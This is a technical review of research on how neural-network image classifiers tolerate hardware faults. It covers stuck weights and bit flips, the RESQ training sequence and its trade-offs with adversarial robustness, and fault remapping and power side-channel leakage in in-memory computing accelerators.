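Real hardware faults can leave some weights stuck at zero instead of changing every weight slightly. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, 2026) simulated permanent faults of this kind. The network had three convolutional layers and one dense layer and also classified MNIST digits. The adversarial version had ten rounds of ordinary training, then five in which half of the loss came from images with pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then set more and more of the weights to zero, up to 80%, and averaged the results over five runs.

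The adversarially trained network lost accuracy earlier than the ordinary one, and the two curves clearly separated after about 20% of the weights had failed. These are the adversarially trained network's results, with the standard deviation over the five runs:

| Weights stuck at zero | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.35% ± 0.16 | 91.17% ± 0.92 |
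| 40% | 70.41% ± 31.10 | 60.47% ± 29.54 |
| 80% | 11.80% ± 0.39 | 11.33% ± 0.22 |

So the faults also removed much of the protection against adversarial images that the extra training had provided. At 80%, the network did barely better than guessing among ten digits.

The average at 40% is hard to interpret because the standard deviation is 31 points. Four runs at 84% and one at 15% would produce the same average and standard deviation, so one collapsed run could account for much of the drop. With only five runs, a rough 95% confidence interval for the average is about 32% to 100%. Dangarikar and Merkel advise readers to rely on the direction of the trend, not its exact size. The adversarially trained network also trained for 50% longer, which may have contributed to the difference.

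The experiment also tested pruning, which permanently removes the smallest weights to save memory. Dangarikar and Merkel found that pruning had no consistent effect on fault tolerance, although having fewer weights to share the computation might be expected to make a network more fragile. With 40% of the weights pruned and 40% of the rest stuck at zero, the adversarially trained network still classified 93.60% of clean images correctly, with a standard deviation of only 1.36 points. With 80% pruned, it classified 72.36% correctly, close to the result without pruning.

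They suggest that adversarial training moves the network's decision boundaries, which separate one class from another, further from the training images, and that faults push the boundaries back. They present this as a hypothesis that their results fit but do not prove. It would explain why faults weaken the protection against adversarial images. It does not by itself explain the earlier loss of accuracy on clean images, since a more distant boundary should leave more room for error. To explain that loss, the same number of faults would also have to move the boundary further after adversarial training than without it.

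A weight stuck at zero is a milder fault than many bit flips because, as in pruning, the weight changes only by its own value, which is usually small. The experiment therefore tests the effect of losing many weights, rather than the few very large errors that flipped exponent bits cause. Even for permanent faults, 20% of all weights is far more than a normally working chip would lose, and below that level the two networks performed similarly.

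An earlier study, *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings* (Duddu, Pillai and colleagues, 2019), found a similar effect in a larger network, which used nine convolutional layers to classify the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. As the share of faulty weights rose from 50% to 90%, the adversarially trained network lost 26.93% in accuracy, while a network trained with a penalty against overfitting lost 1.14%. However, the comparison does not include an ordinary network, and such a penalty is itself a way to improve fault tolerance.

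For ordinary networks, Duddu and colleagues estimated fault tolerance from overfitting, measured as the gap between accuracy on training images and on new ones, rather than measuring the effect of faults directly. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 17.22 percentage points with adversarial training and 9.26 without it. For a dense network on small pictures of clothing, the gap was almost the same, at 8.83 points with adversarial training and 8.60 without it. The spread of the weights is more relevant to faults. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the weights was 0.125 in the adversarially trained network and 0.032 in the one with the penalty. A wide spread suggests that the network depends heavily on a few large weights, like the network with one neuron instead of ten copies.

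### Bit flips in larger networks

The strongest evidence comes from Fasfous, Frickenstein and colleagues (2022). *Mind the Scaling Factors* tested two 8-bit image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-56, on a hardware accelerator. While each network ran, a module in the accelerator flipped one of the top three bits of a weight or an activation as it entered a multiplier, at rates from one in 500 to one in ten calculations on the affected multipliers. Each network classified 10,000 CIFAR-10 images under 90 combinations of fault settings.

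A fault counted as a failure if it changed the network's answer, whether or not the original answer was correct. The table gives the average failure rates. The rows with weight decay show an attempt to reduce these failures by penalizing large weights 125 times more strongly than in the standard adversarial training.

| Network and training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on adversarial images | Failures, all faults | Failures, faults in weights | Failures, faults in activations |
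|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, ordinary | 92.0% | 1.0% | 29% | 19% | 39% |
| ResNet-20, adversarial | 81.6% | 72.9% | 47% | 30% | 64% |
| ResNet-20, adversarial with strong weight decay | 77.7% | 70.4% | 40% | 33% | 47% |
| ResNet-56, ordinary | 92.9% | 4.5% | 22% | 17% | 28% |
| ResNet-56, adversarial | 82.7% | 72.7% | 43% | 30% | 56% |
| ResNet-56, adversarial with strong weight decay | 83.4% | 74.7% | 36% | 31% | 42% |

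Adversarial training raised the failure rate by 62% on ResNet-20 and 95% on ResNet-56. The relative difference was larger when faults were rarer. On ResNet-56, adversarial training raised the failure rate from 13% to 35% with a flip in one of every 200 calculations, but from 49% to 66% with a flip in one of every ten. Dangarikar and Merkel's networks, by contrast, differed only at high fault rates. But even the lowest fault rate that Fasfous and colleagues tested is far above what radiation would cause. Soltan Mohammadi, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *RESQ*, found the same trade-off when they flipped random bits in the weights of a ResNet-18.

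Fasfous and colleagues trace the problem to the quantization step, which they call the scaling factor. In some layers, the step was about seven times as large in the adversarially trained networks as in the ordinary ones. A larger step means that flipping a bit changes a value more. For example, flipping the bit worth 64 steps changes a value by 1.28 if the step is 0.02, and by 8.96 if the step is 0.14. They argue that adversarial images force the network to handle unusual pixel values, which widens the range of its weights and activations and so enlarges the step.

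As with weight clipping, only the size of the error relative to the layer's other values matters. A larger step is therefore harmful if a few extreme values widen the range while most values stay small.

The repair only partly supports this explanation. Strong weight decay brought the steps in the convolutional layers back to roughly their ordinary size, but it removed only about a third of the increase in failures on ResNet-56 and two fifths on ResNet-20. Faults in activations caused fewer failures than before, but faults in weights caused slightly more. Fasfous and colleagues attribute the remaining weakness to the networks' normalization layers, whose parameters weight decay does not directly reduce.

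Lower confidence may also reduce fault tolerance. In adversarially trained classifiers, the gap between the highest class score and the next is usually smaller, so a smaller error is enough to change the answer. Stutz and colleagues found that making a network less confident greatly reduced its tolerance of random bit errors.

### Evidence that the two goals can agree

Hardware faults can sometimes help against adversarial images. *Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (2021) reports that random bit errors in low-voltage memory improved accuracy on adversarial images when the researchers chose suitable layers and error rates. Errors in stored activations helped more than errors in weights. These experiments tested whether faults help against attacks, so they do not show that adversarial training helps against faults. Random errors can also make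 adversarial images harder to find without making the network itself more robust.

The more serious counter-evidence comes from *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021), which compared many versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. It measured how much random weight changes raised the loss on adversarial images. The networks that best resisted adversarial images were generally also the least sensitive to these changes. Weight clipping, which provided most of the protection against random bit errors in the earlier experiments, also improved resistance to adversarial images.

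They limited the changes in each layer in proportion to the size of its weights, because absolute measures can be misleading. Doubling the scale of one network reduced the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a common measure of sensitivity, from 1,990 to 505, and halving the scale raised it to 7,936, although neither change affected the network's robustness. Tsai and colleagues used the same absolute limit for every network, so differences in the size of the weights could explain some of their result. This objection does not apply to weights stuck at zero or to the bit flips on the accelerator, because the size of those errors depends on the network's own values.

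The comparison covers only adversarially trained networks, so it does not contradict the finding that ordinary networks tolerate faults better. Late in adversarial training, the network begins to overfit, and its loss keeps falling on adversarial versions of the training images but rises on adversarial versions of new images. It also becomes more sensitive to weight changes, which fits the link that Duddu and colleagues drew between overfitting and poor fault tolerance. Stopping earlier or clipping the weights might therefore improve resistance to both adversarial images and faults, and so reduce the difference from ordinary networks, but Stutz, Hein and Schiele did not test their networks with hardware faults.

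## RESQ, a training sequence for both goals

A designer can train a neural network to resist adversarial examples and hardware faults one after the other, so that the later training repairs what the earlier training damaged. RESQ, by Soltan Mohammadi and colleagues, takes this approach. It trains an image classifier first on ordinary images, then to ignore small changes to its inputs, and then to tolerate flipped bits in its weights. Finally, it converts the weights to integers and stores three copies of each weight's top bits.

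### Learning to ignore fine detail

The ordinary training uses mixup, a common method that blends pairs of images and their labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

The software draws λ at random for each pair. With λ = 0.7, the input might be a blend of 70% cat picture and 30% dog picture, and the network should assign those probabilities to the two classes. Mixup is meant to improve accuracy on new images. It may also make the network less confident, and lower confidence greatly reduced tolerance of bit errors in experiments by Stutz and colleagues.

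The next stage uses bit plane feature consistency (BPFC), a method that Addepalli, Vivek and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes*, introduced. An adversarial example usually changes each pixel by only a few of its 256 brightness levels. BPFC therefore trains the network to give nearly the same scores for an image and for a coarse copy without the lowest k bits of each pixel. For CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues used k = 5 and made the copy in four steps:

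- Add random noise between −2ᵏ⁻² and 2ᵏ⁻², here −8 and 8.
- Set the lowest k bits to zero, which rounds the value down to a multiple of 32.
- Add 2ᵏ⁻¹, here 16, so that the copy is on average about as bright as the original.
- Cut off any value outside the range from 0 to 255.

A pixel of 100 becomes 112 three times out of four and 80 otherwise. Training then minimizes

L(f(x), y) + μ‖g(x) − g(x_q)‖²

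where x_q is the coarse copy, g gives the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities, and μ sets the weight of the second term. The formulas for RESQ omit the last two steps. If the software omitted them too, the copies were about 16 levels darker than the originals.

BPFC needs no adversarial examples, so it trained a ResNet-18 almost four times as fast as standard adversarial training, but it protects less. Addepalli and colleagues tested it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that changes the image in many small steps, and limited the change to 8 levels per pixel. Under this attack, accuracy was 0% without a defence, 34.4% with BPFC and 47.0% with adversarial training. BPFC also lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.3% to 82.4%.

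In RESQ, the same stage lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy by only 0.7 points. Addepalli and colleagues found that a heavier consistency term raises adversarial accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, so RESQ probably applies the method much more weakly.

Even so, this stage made ResNet-18 less fault-tolerant, as adversarial training had done to networks in studies by Dangarikar and Merkel and others. BPFC does not use adversarial images, so they are evidently not necessary for this effect.

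### Freezing some layers and damaging the rest

Soltan Mohammadi and colleagues argue that the two goals can interfere with each other when a network trains for both at once, because flipping weights may undo the consistency that BPFC produces. They therefore train for the goals in sequence and, during fault training, freeze the layers that seem to matter most for adversarial robustness.

To find these layers, the software measures the gradient of the loss with respect to each layer's weights near the end of BPFC training. A large gradient means that small changes to the layer would change the loss a lot. Because single measurements fluctuate, the software keeps a running average for each layer:

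mₜ = β‖∇L‖ + (1 − β)mₜ₋₁

With β = 0.1, an old average of 2 and a new measurement of 3 give a new average of 2.1. The software freezes every layer whose average exceeds a threshold. In ResNet-18, most of the frozen layers were in the early blocks, near the input.

In the remaining layers, the software flips each bit with a fixed probability and minimizes

L(f(x; w), y) + μ E‖f(x; w) − f(x; w̃)‖²

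where w̃ again stands for the damaged weights. This has the same form as the BPFC loss, with damaged weights in place of a coarse image.

Earlier experiments support freezing the early layers. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, retrained different parts of image classifiers and found that the weakness to adversarial examples lies mainly in the layers that extract simple features. Retraining only the later layers did not make a network robust. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, reset the last few blocks of adversarially trained networks and retrained those blocks on clean images. The networks stayed robust when only a few blocks were retrained, but suddenly lost their robustness when the retraining extended further towards the input.

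There is less evidence that training for both goals at once would fail. Soltan Mohammadi and colleagues do not report a network trained that way. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, tested a method that changes images and weights together during training. In two comparisons with ordinary adversarial training, it raised accuracy under a strong set of attacks from 79.5% to 80.1% and from 84.8% to 86.3%. Clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points in the first and rose by half a point in the second. The weight changes were small and the tests included no hardware faults, but the two kinds of training did not obviously conflict. Tsai and colleagues also got their best results by combining the two.

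Freezing also limits fault training, because RESQ simulates faults only in the unfrozen layers, while real faults can strike any layer. The frozen layers, whose weights affect the loss most, get no fault training, and the later layers do not learn to cope with errors that start there. Only the last stage of RESQ protects the frozen layers. An alternative might be to train every layer but discourage changes that destroy robustness. Shafahi and colleagues preserved adversarial robustness this way while retraining whole networks for new tasks, though they did not simulate faults.

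### Storing the top bits three times

The last stage adapts a method from Nazari, Taheri and colleagues (2024), in *FORTUNE*. It converts each weight w to an unsigned b-bit integer:

q = round((w − w_min) / s), where s = (w_max − w_min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

The software searches for a suitable number of bits between two limits. It starts in the middle, tests accuracy with and without simulated faults, and halves the range until both results are good enough. It then stores one or more of the top bits of each weight three times and uses the majority value.

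Soltan Mohammadi and colleagues write that removing the sign bit makes the weights more resistant to flips, but this is true only of some layers. Suppose a layer's weights run from −1 to 1 and b = 8. The unsigned format stores the weight 0.5 as 191, or 10111111, and flipping the top bit gives 63, which stands for about −0.51. A signed format gives almost the same error. If the weights run from −0.2 to 1, the unsigned format has a smaller step, and the same flip changes a weight by about 0.6 instead of 1.

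Tripling helps in every layer. If each stored bit flips independently with probability p, the majority is wrong when two or three of the copies flip, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

At p = 0.01, this is about 0.0003, or one in 3,400 instead of one in 100. In a network with 11 million weights, about 3,300 top bits would be wrong instead of 110,000. At p = 0.000001, the chance falls from one in a million to one in 330 billion.

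The other bits still flip as often as before. Each bit adds to a weight's average squared error in proportion to the square of its value and its chance of being wrong. In an 8-bit weight at p = 0.01, tripling the top bit removes about 73% of this error, and tripling the top two about 91%. Soltan Mohammadi and colleagues do not state how many bits they tripled or how wide their final weights are. Tripling need not take extra memory if the search produces a narrower format. A 5-bit weight with its top bit tripled takes seven bits, one fewer than an ordinary 8-bit weight.

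The formula also assumes that the copies fail independently. A particle strike that flips neighbouring cells could change two adjacent copies at once, so the designer should store the copies apart.

An attacker who can choose which bits to flip needs two flips instead of one to change a tripled bit, so tripling at most doubles the number of flips an attack needs. If only the top bit is tripled, the attacker can use two flips to change one weight by 128 steps, or to change two weights by 64 steps each by flipping their unprotected second bits.

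Needing a second flip hinders attackers more when they cannot freely choose which bits to flip. With ECC off, GPUThor flipped about one bit in 75,000 on the A6000. If 11 million weights lay at random positions in such memory, the attacker could flip the top bit of about 150 of them. With tripled top bits, the chance of finding even one weight with two vulnerable copies of its top bit would be under 1%. But the attacker could still flip about 150 second-highest bits.

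### Results for four networks

Soltan Mohammadi and colleagues compared each finished network with a quantized version of the original. They tested VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, EfficientNet-B0 on German traffic signs, and Swin-Tiny, a transformer, on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Each entry in the table gives accuracy before and after RESQ. FGSM, one of the attacks in the table, changes every pixel in a single step.

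| Network | Limit on pixel changes | FGSM | PGD | Highest bit error rate tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 0.1 | 36.92% → 50.94% | 12.28% → 27.57% | 10.01% → 13.95% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.1 | 41.95% → 52.30% | 12.68% → 31.01% | 9.99% → 74.71% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.001 | 58.39% → 86.35% | 46.57% → 83.55% | 86.17% → 93.68% |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.0005 | 33.80% → 35.29% | 28.03% → 27.52% | 44.50% → 62.46% |

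The highest bit error rate tested was 0.01 for ResNet-18 and 0.005 for Swin-Tiny. ResNet-18 benefited most from the fault protection, with its accuracy rising from 18.92% to 90.58% at the middle error rate. VGG-11's accuracy rose by less than one percentage point at its middle rate and was still close to chance at its highest rate.

Much of ResNet-18's improvement probably comes from the last stage. In a separate test after each stage, fault training recovered part of the tolerance lost during BPFC, but the network remained less tolerant than the original. Soltan Mohammadi and colleagues later write that fault training restored the earlier level, which contradicts this test. They do not report results for the original network with tripled bits and no special training, so it is unclear how much the training contributed. Stutz and colleagues reached 93.6% at a bit error rate of 0.01 without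 tripled bits, using weight clipping and random bit errors in training. However, they used a different network and did not also aim for adversarial robustness.

The cost in clean accuracy varied widely:

| Network | Original | After BPFC | After fault training | After the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 90.44% | 90.05% | 89.26% | 89.83% |
| ResNet-18 | 92.82% | 92.13% | 91.34% | 91.69% |
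| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.89% | 99.73% | 99.05% | 96.40% |
| Swin-Tiny | 85.30% | 81.39% | 78.20% | 73.12% |

Swin-Tiny lost 12 points of clean accuracy and gained almost no resistance to adversarial examples. For this network, tripling the top bits without the adversarial stage might have been better.

### Whether fault training also helps against adversarial examples

In the stage-by-stage test on ResNet-18, BPFC improved accuracy under FGSM but reduced fault tolerance, while fault training improved both. Soltan Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that making a network more fault-tolerant generally helps against adversarial examples, but that the reverse does not generally hold.

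Zhang and colleagues explain why part of this is plausible. A layer with weights W turns its input x into Wx. If the input changes by δ, the layer outputs Wx + Wδ, and if the weights change by Δ, it outputs Wx + Δx. In both cases the later layers receive a value with a small error, so training them to tolerate one kind of error may help with the other.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that repeatedly shifts the weights in a harmful direction and trains the network to perform well with the shifted weights. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 37.9% to 56.4%, and clean accuracy did not fall. But the attack could change each pixel by only one brightness level, and adversarial training reached 81.8% in the same test. The weight shifts used in training were also far smaller than the changes many bit flips cause.

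This argument alone would predict that the benefit is mutual. It is not, possibly because a network can resist adversarial examples by filtering out small input changes in its early layers, though neither paper gives this explanation. The later layers would then rarely receive errors during training, so they would not learn to tolerate them. Faults can start in any layer, so training against them affects more of the network. The experiments on retraining late layers fit this explanation because they also indicate that most of the adversarial robustness is near the input.

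RESQ provides only weak evidence for the asymmetry. It tests one network, one attack and one order of training, with the early layers frozen. Nobody ran the stages in the opposite order or continued the training without simulated flips. Shafahi and colleagues found that retraining the last block on clean images, without faults, slightly improved adversarial robustness, so the gain in RESQ could have come from further training of the later layers rather than from the simulated flips.

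Studies of noisy hardware do not settle the question either. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024) links random noise in analog chips to greater resistance to adversarial attacks, but that noise is present while the network runs, whereas RESQ simulates its flips only during training.

### Weak attacks and inconsistent figures

All five attacks on RESQ follow the gradient of the loss, and none was designed against RESQ's defence. Two of them, IFGSM and BIM, are essentially the same method. Gradient attacks can fail because a defence makes the gradient misleading, even though harmful changes to the image still exist. This happened when Addepalli and colleagues replaced the squared difference in BPFC's loss with an absolute one. That version kept a clean accuracy of 92.1% and seemed more robust, but when they restarted the attack from 100 random points, accuracy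 on a sample of images fell from 37.5% to 24.8%. The standard version of BPFC passed this check and also withstood attacks designed against it. RESQ changes the network further after BPFC, so it needs to be tested separately.

The attacks on RESQ also appear weak. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the limit of 0.1 for ResNet-18 equals about 25 brightness levels. The unprotected network still classified 12.68% of images correctly under PGD. Addepalli and colleagues measured 0% for an unprotected ResNet-18 with a limit of only 8 levels, and an attacker with a larger limit should do at least as well. Either the attack on RESQ took too few steps or its limit refers to a different pixel scale.

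For the other two networks, EfficientNet and Swin-Tiny, the limits are too small to represent a practical attack on an image file. On the same scale, 0.001 is about a quarter of a brightness level and 0.0005 is about an eighth, so rounding the pixels to whole levels would undo the attack. Both networks seem less robust, because changes this small halved their accuracy when they were unprotected. Soltan Mohammadi and colleagues, however, explain the small limits by calling the two networks more robust.

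The results also include larger gains than the reported "up to" 10.35 points against attacks and 12.47 points against faults. Those two figures come from ResNet-18, the first under FGSM and the second at the lowest bit error rate. EfficientNet gained 37 points under PGD, and ResNet-18 gained almost 72 points at its middle bit error rate.

The clean accuracies are harder to reconcile. In the attack results, every protected network is more accurate on clean images than its unprotected counterpart. But for VGG-11, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet, the unprotected accuracies there are identical to the final RESQ accuracies in the stage-by-stage results. ResNet-18's two figures are swapped between the two sets of results, with the attack results giving 92.82% for the protected network and 91.69% for the unprotected one. Some values may be in the wrong rows. Protected VGG-11 is also more accurate at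 the lowest bit error rate (91.21%) than without faults (90.02%). The conclusion that RESQ does not sacrifice clean accuracy is therefore unreliable, and the stage-by-stage results contradict it for Swin-Tiny.

Soltan Mohammadi and colleagues tested only random bit flips, so RESQ's resistance to flips chosen by an attacker is unknown. If all 13 flips in Rakin and colleagues' attack on ResNet-18 hit top bits, repeating the attack with those bits tripled would take 26 flips, but a new search could find a smaller set of flips among the bits that have only one copy.

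## Reliability and power leakage in in-memory computing

Most accelerators move a network's weights out of memory before multiplying them, which takes time and energy. In-memory computing avoids much of this movement by multiplying where the chip stores the weights. However, manufacturing differences between memory cells change the effective weights. The chip's power use also depends on its data, so anyone who measures the power may learn something about the inputs or the weights.

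In the analog version, a grid of memory cells does the arithmetic. Each weight is a cell's conductance G, the inverse of its resistance, and each input is a voltage V on a row of cells. A cell passes a current of G × V, and the currents in column j add up to

Iⱼ = Σᵢ Gᵢⱼ Vᵢ

Device variation changes the conductances and so lowers the network's accuracy, as *ClipFormer* (2024) explains.

Suppose a column has two cells with resistances of 5 and 15 kilohms, and their inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts, respectively. The currents are 40 and 6.7 microamperes, for a total of 46.7. If a defect raises the first cell's resistance to 15 kilohms, the total drops to 20 microamperes. Each cell uses GV² of power, where G is its conductance and V is its input voltage, so the column without the defect uses 8.7 microwatts. If the two inputs are swapped, it uses 4.7 microwatts.

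Until recently, the evidence for such leakage in analog in-memory chips came from simulations. *Practical Power Side-Channel Attack on Analog Compute-in-Memory Macro* (Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues, 2026) reports the first measurements on a manufactured chip. The researchers used only the chip's power consumption to reconstruct a medical scan that a network was processing. The reconstruction scored up to 0.71 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical images.

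### How ARMOR-IMC moves important weights

In *ARMOR-IMC*, Chowdhury, Zand and Salehi (2026) address both problems without retraining the network. They simulate a chip with magnetic memory cells whose resistance is either 5 or 15 kilohms. If a cell's oxide layer is slightly too thin, the current that reads the cell can also flip it. These faults may occur naturally, or an insider at the factory may cause them on purpose, but the tests use only random flips.

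The test network has three layers and classifies MNIST digits. Its accuracy without faults is only 69%, compared with over 98% for the small network that Dangarikar and Merkel used on the same task. Accuracy falls to 66.25% when 5% of all bits are flipped and to 23.25% when 25% are flipped.

ARMOR-IMC divides each layer into units of up to 32 × 32 cells. The first layer has 400 inputs, a bias and 120 outputs, so it needs 13 × 4 = 52 units. The second layer needs 12 units and the third needs three.

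To calculate the Variation Impact Score, the software flips 50–90% of the bits in one unit, leaves the other units intact, and measures accuracy on 100 test images. It repeats this for every unit and ranks the units by how much accuracy was lost. Since every unit gets the same simulated faults, the score measures how much the network depends on the weights in a unit, not how reliable the unit's cells are.

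The mapping step then finds the unit whose stored weights differ most, on average, from the correct ones. It swaps this unit's contents with those of a unit in the same layer that matters less to the network, so the damaged cells hold less important weights. The two units must have compatible dimensions, and if several candidates score equally, the software picks the one with the lowest average power.

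Remapping was hardly needed in the first layer, where accuracy stayed at about 61% even with a heavily damaged unit. In the third layer, flipping 90% of a unit's bits reduced accuracy to 17%, and remapping doubled it to 34%. That is still only half of the fault-free accuracy, although Chowdhury and colleagues describe the result as near-baseline.

Small layers offer few places to move weights. In the second layer, remapping reduced accuracy from 61% to 58% at a 50% flip rate. The damaged unit was at the edge of the grid and measured 32 × 20 cells. By the paper's formula, only two other units in the layer have that size. Spare units would give the software more places to move weights, but they would take up extra area.

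### Measuring leakage and adding random power

Leakage Per Inference is the standard deviation of the chip's average power across inputs. A value of zero would mean that the chip uses the same average power for every image. In the simulations, the leakage was about 0.059 watts, while the chip used about 4.6 watts in total. Average power ranged from 4.604 watts for images of the digit 5 to 4.678 watts for images of the digit 6.

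These averages reveal only a little about which digit an image shows. Assuming each digit appeared equally often, differences between digits account for about 15% of the variation in power, and the rest comes from differences between images of the same digit. The measure also provides no direct information about the weights, because it compares inputs on a chip whose weights stay the same.

Chowdhury and colleagues first tried adding just enough power to bring every input up to the same total. This cut Leakage Per Inference by over 96% in the first two layers, but it requires knowing each input's power use in advance. They therefore switched to adding a random amount between 0.2 and 0.4 watts during each inference, which raised power use by about 0.3 watts, or 6.5%. They give no figure for the added area.

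Leakage Per Inference cannot show whether the random version works, because random power increases the standard deviation. Adding random power to the original variation would raise Leakage Per Inference from 0.059 to about 0.083 watts. Chowdhury and colleagues instead note that the power ranges for different digits now overlap. The ranges for the digits 0 and 1 are 4.79–4.97 and 4.93–5.12 watts, with a reported overlap of 0.034 watts. If measurements were spread evenly over each range, about four in five would still fall outside the overlap and reveal which digit the chip had processed.

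A standard leakage test gives a similar picture. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) describes the use of Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two average power readings by its statistical uncertainty:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

In this formula, m is the average of each set of measurements, s is its standard deviation and n is its size. A t-value beyond about ±4.5 indicates leakage. With 40 images each of the digits 0 and 6, the figures in *ARMOR-IMC* give a t-value of about 7.8. The random power would lower it to about 4.6, still just over the threshold. Restoring the original value would take about 2.8 times as many measurements.

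The random part also averages out when the chip processes the same input repeatedly. Its standard deviation is about 0.058 watts for one run and 0.006 watts for the average of 100 runs. Chowdhury and colleagues criticize fixed balancing as vulnerable to averaging, but they did not test the random version against averaging or carry out a power analysis attack on either version.

### Whether the most reliable mapping leaks least

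Remapping alone left Leakage Per Inference at about 0.059 watts for every swap tested in the first layer. Reliability and leakage were therefore nearly independent in these simulations, and optimizing only the mapping would improve accuracy without reducing leakage.

This is unsurprising. If each weight still receives the same input voltage after a swap, the sum of GV² over the whole chip stays the same, apart from effects of defects and wiring, so rearranging the weights can do little to reduce variation in total power. However, Chowdhury and colleagues never searched for the mapping that leaks least. The software uses power only to break ties, and it uses average power, which can be low even if power varies strongly with the input.

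The two goals could conflict more directly if the designer also wants to keep the arrangement of the weights secret. Rahman and Burleson (2025), in *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays*, propose a keyed permutation to protect weights from someone who gains access to the hardware. In simulations, it added less than 10% to area, delay and power. But if the key determines which cells hold which weights, the designer can no longer freely reserve the best cells for the most important weights. Nobody appears to have tested keyed permutation together with this kind of placement.

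### Whether redundancy increases leakage

ARMOR-IMC moves weights without copying them. Redundancy might be riskier than this, because each repeated computation on a secret gives an observer another chance to measure it. The risk depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance in power consumption caused by the secret divided by the variance from everything else. Three identical circuits running at once triple the signal, which multiplies its variance by nine. If all the noise comes from the measuring equipment, the ratio also rises ninefold.

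Most experiments on this question used circuits for the AES cipher and counted how many power measurements an attacker needed to recover the key. Regazzoni, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2008), in *Can knowledge regarding the presence of countermeasures against fault attacks simplify power attacks…*, simulated one AES substitution table with added noise. Říha, Miškovský and colleagues, in *Influence of Fault-Tolerance Techniques on Power-Analysis Resistance of Cryptographic Design*, measured a complete AES circuit on a programmable chip (FPGA). The results table gives these counts, and a lower count means worse leakage.

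| Fault protection | Regazzoni and colleagues, simulated | Říha and colleagues, measured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 850 |
| Parity check | 130 | 950 |
| Remainder after division by 3 | 100 | – |
| Three copies of each round's circuit | – | 900 |
| Three copies of the whole cipher | – | 812 |
| Each round repeated three times | – | 1,025 |
| Whole cipher repeated three times | – | 1,037 |

In the simulation, leakage grew with the number of check bits. Check bits depend on the same data as the bits they protect, so they add to the signal even if the attacker does not know they exist. Říha and colleagues found no such effect and called all their differences statistically insignificant. That is probably too cautious for repetition in time, since each figure is the median of 50 sets of measurements. But they also suggest that the increase may be a measurement artifact, because their oscilloscope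 recorded the same number of samples over a longer computation and so captured each step in less detail.

Other studies mostly found that protection against faults increases leakage. Luo, Fei and colleagues (2014) tested six schemes in *Side-channel Power Analysis of Different Protection Schemes Against Fault Attacks on AES*, and all six increased leakage. Cojocar, Papagiannopoulos and Timmers (2017), in *Instruction Duplication*, found that software that executes each instruction more than once also leaks more, and that the duplication did not provide strong protection against deliberate faults. Pahlevanzadeh, Dofe and Yu (2016), in *Assessing CPA Resistance of AES with Different Fault Tolerance Mechanisms*, found that duplicated hardware made attacks more efficient, but that the effect of redundancy depends on its type, the part of the cipher it protects and how the attacker models power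 use.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the circuits differ in what else they compute at the same time. AES works on 16 bytes at once, and for an attacker interested in one byte, the power used by the other 15 is noise. Tripling the whole cipher triples this noise along with the signal, so the signal-to-noise ratio hardly changes. Regazzoni and colleagues simulated a single table, so no other bytes added noise. Miškovský (2019), in *Side-Channel Analysis*, adds that a tripled circuit draws more current, which may make the power supply noisier, and that the voting circuit also adds noise.

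The copies need not be identical. *Side-Channel Attacks on Triple Modular Redundancy Schemes* (Almeida, Aksoy et al., 2021) simulated three AES circuits running in parallel. When the circuits were identical or nearly so, a side-channel attack recovered the targeted part of the key for all ten keys tested, though it needed more data than with a single circuit. When the circuits performed the same function but had different structures, the attack failed for all ten keys, even with 2,000 inputs. An attack designed for the three different circuits might do better.

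### What would carry over to neural networks

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a measurement of how redundancy affects leakage in a neural network accelerator. The cipher results would carry over if the redundant copies processed the same secret, their power use depended on it in the same way, and the surrounding noise did not grow as fast as the signal.

Noise from parallel circuits behaves differently in a neural network than in a cipher. Parallel circuits in a cipher usually process different inputs, so their power use is independent. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) measured the power use of an FPGA on which several units multiplied the same input by different weights. Because the shared input links the units' power use, the usual formulas for ciphers do not apply. The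 weights could be recovered with one unit, but with eight or more, power measurements of the whole chip revealed none of them. In noise-free simulations, the limit for recovering weights was about 15 units, and the signal-to-noise ratio needed was 0.045 on average.

These figures suggest that selective redundancy could be less secure than tripling everything. Suppose that one unit processes an important weight while 40 others process different ones, and treat their power use as independent for simplicity. The ratio for the important weight is 1/40, or 0.025, which is too low for an attack. If the designer triples only this weight and all three copies run at once, the ratio rises to 9/40, or 0.225. If the designer triples all 41 weights, it stays at 0.025, apart from measurement noise. Designers often protect only the most sensitive parts, which could make those parts easier to attack. Tripling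 bits only in storage, as RESQ does, avoids repeating the multiplication, although reading three copies may still leak information.

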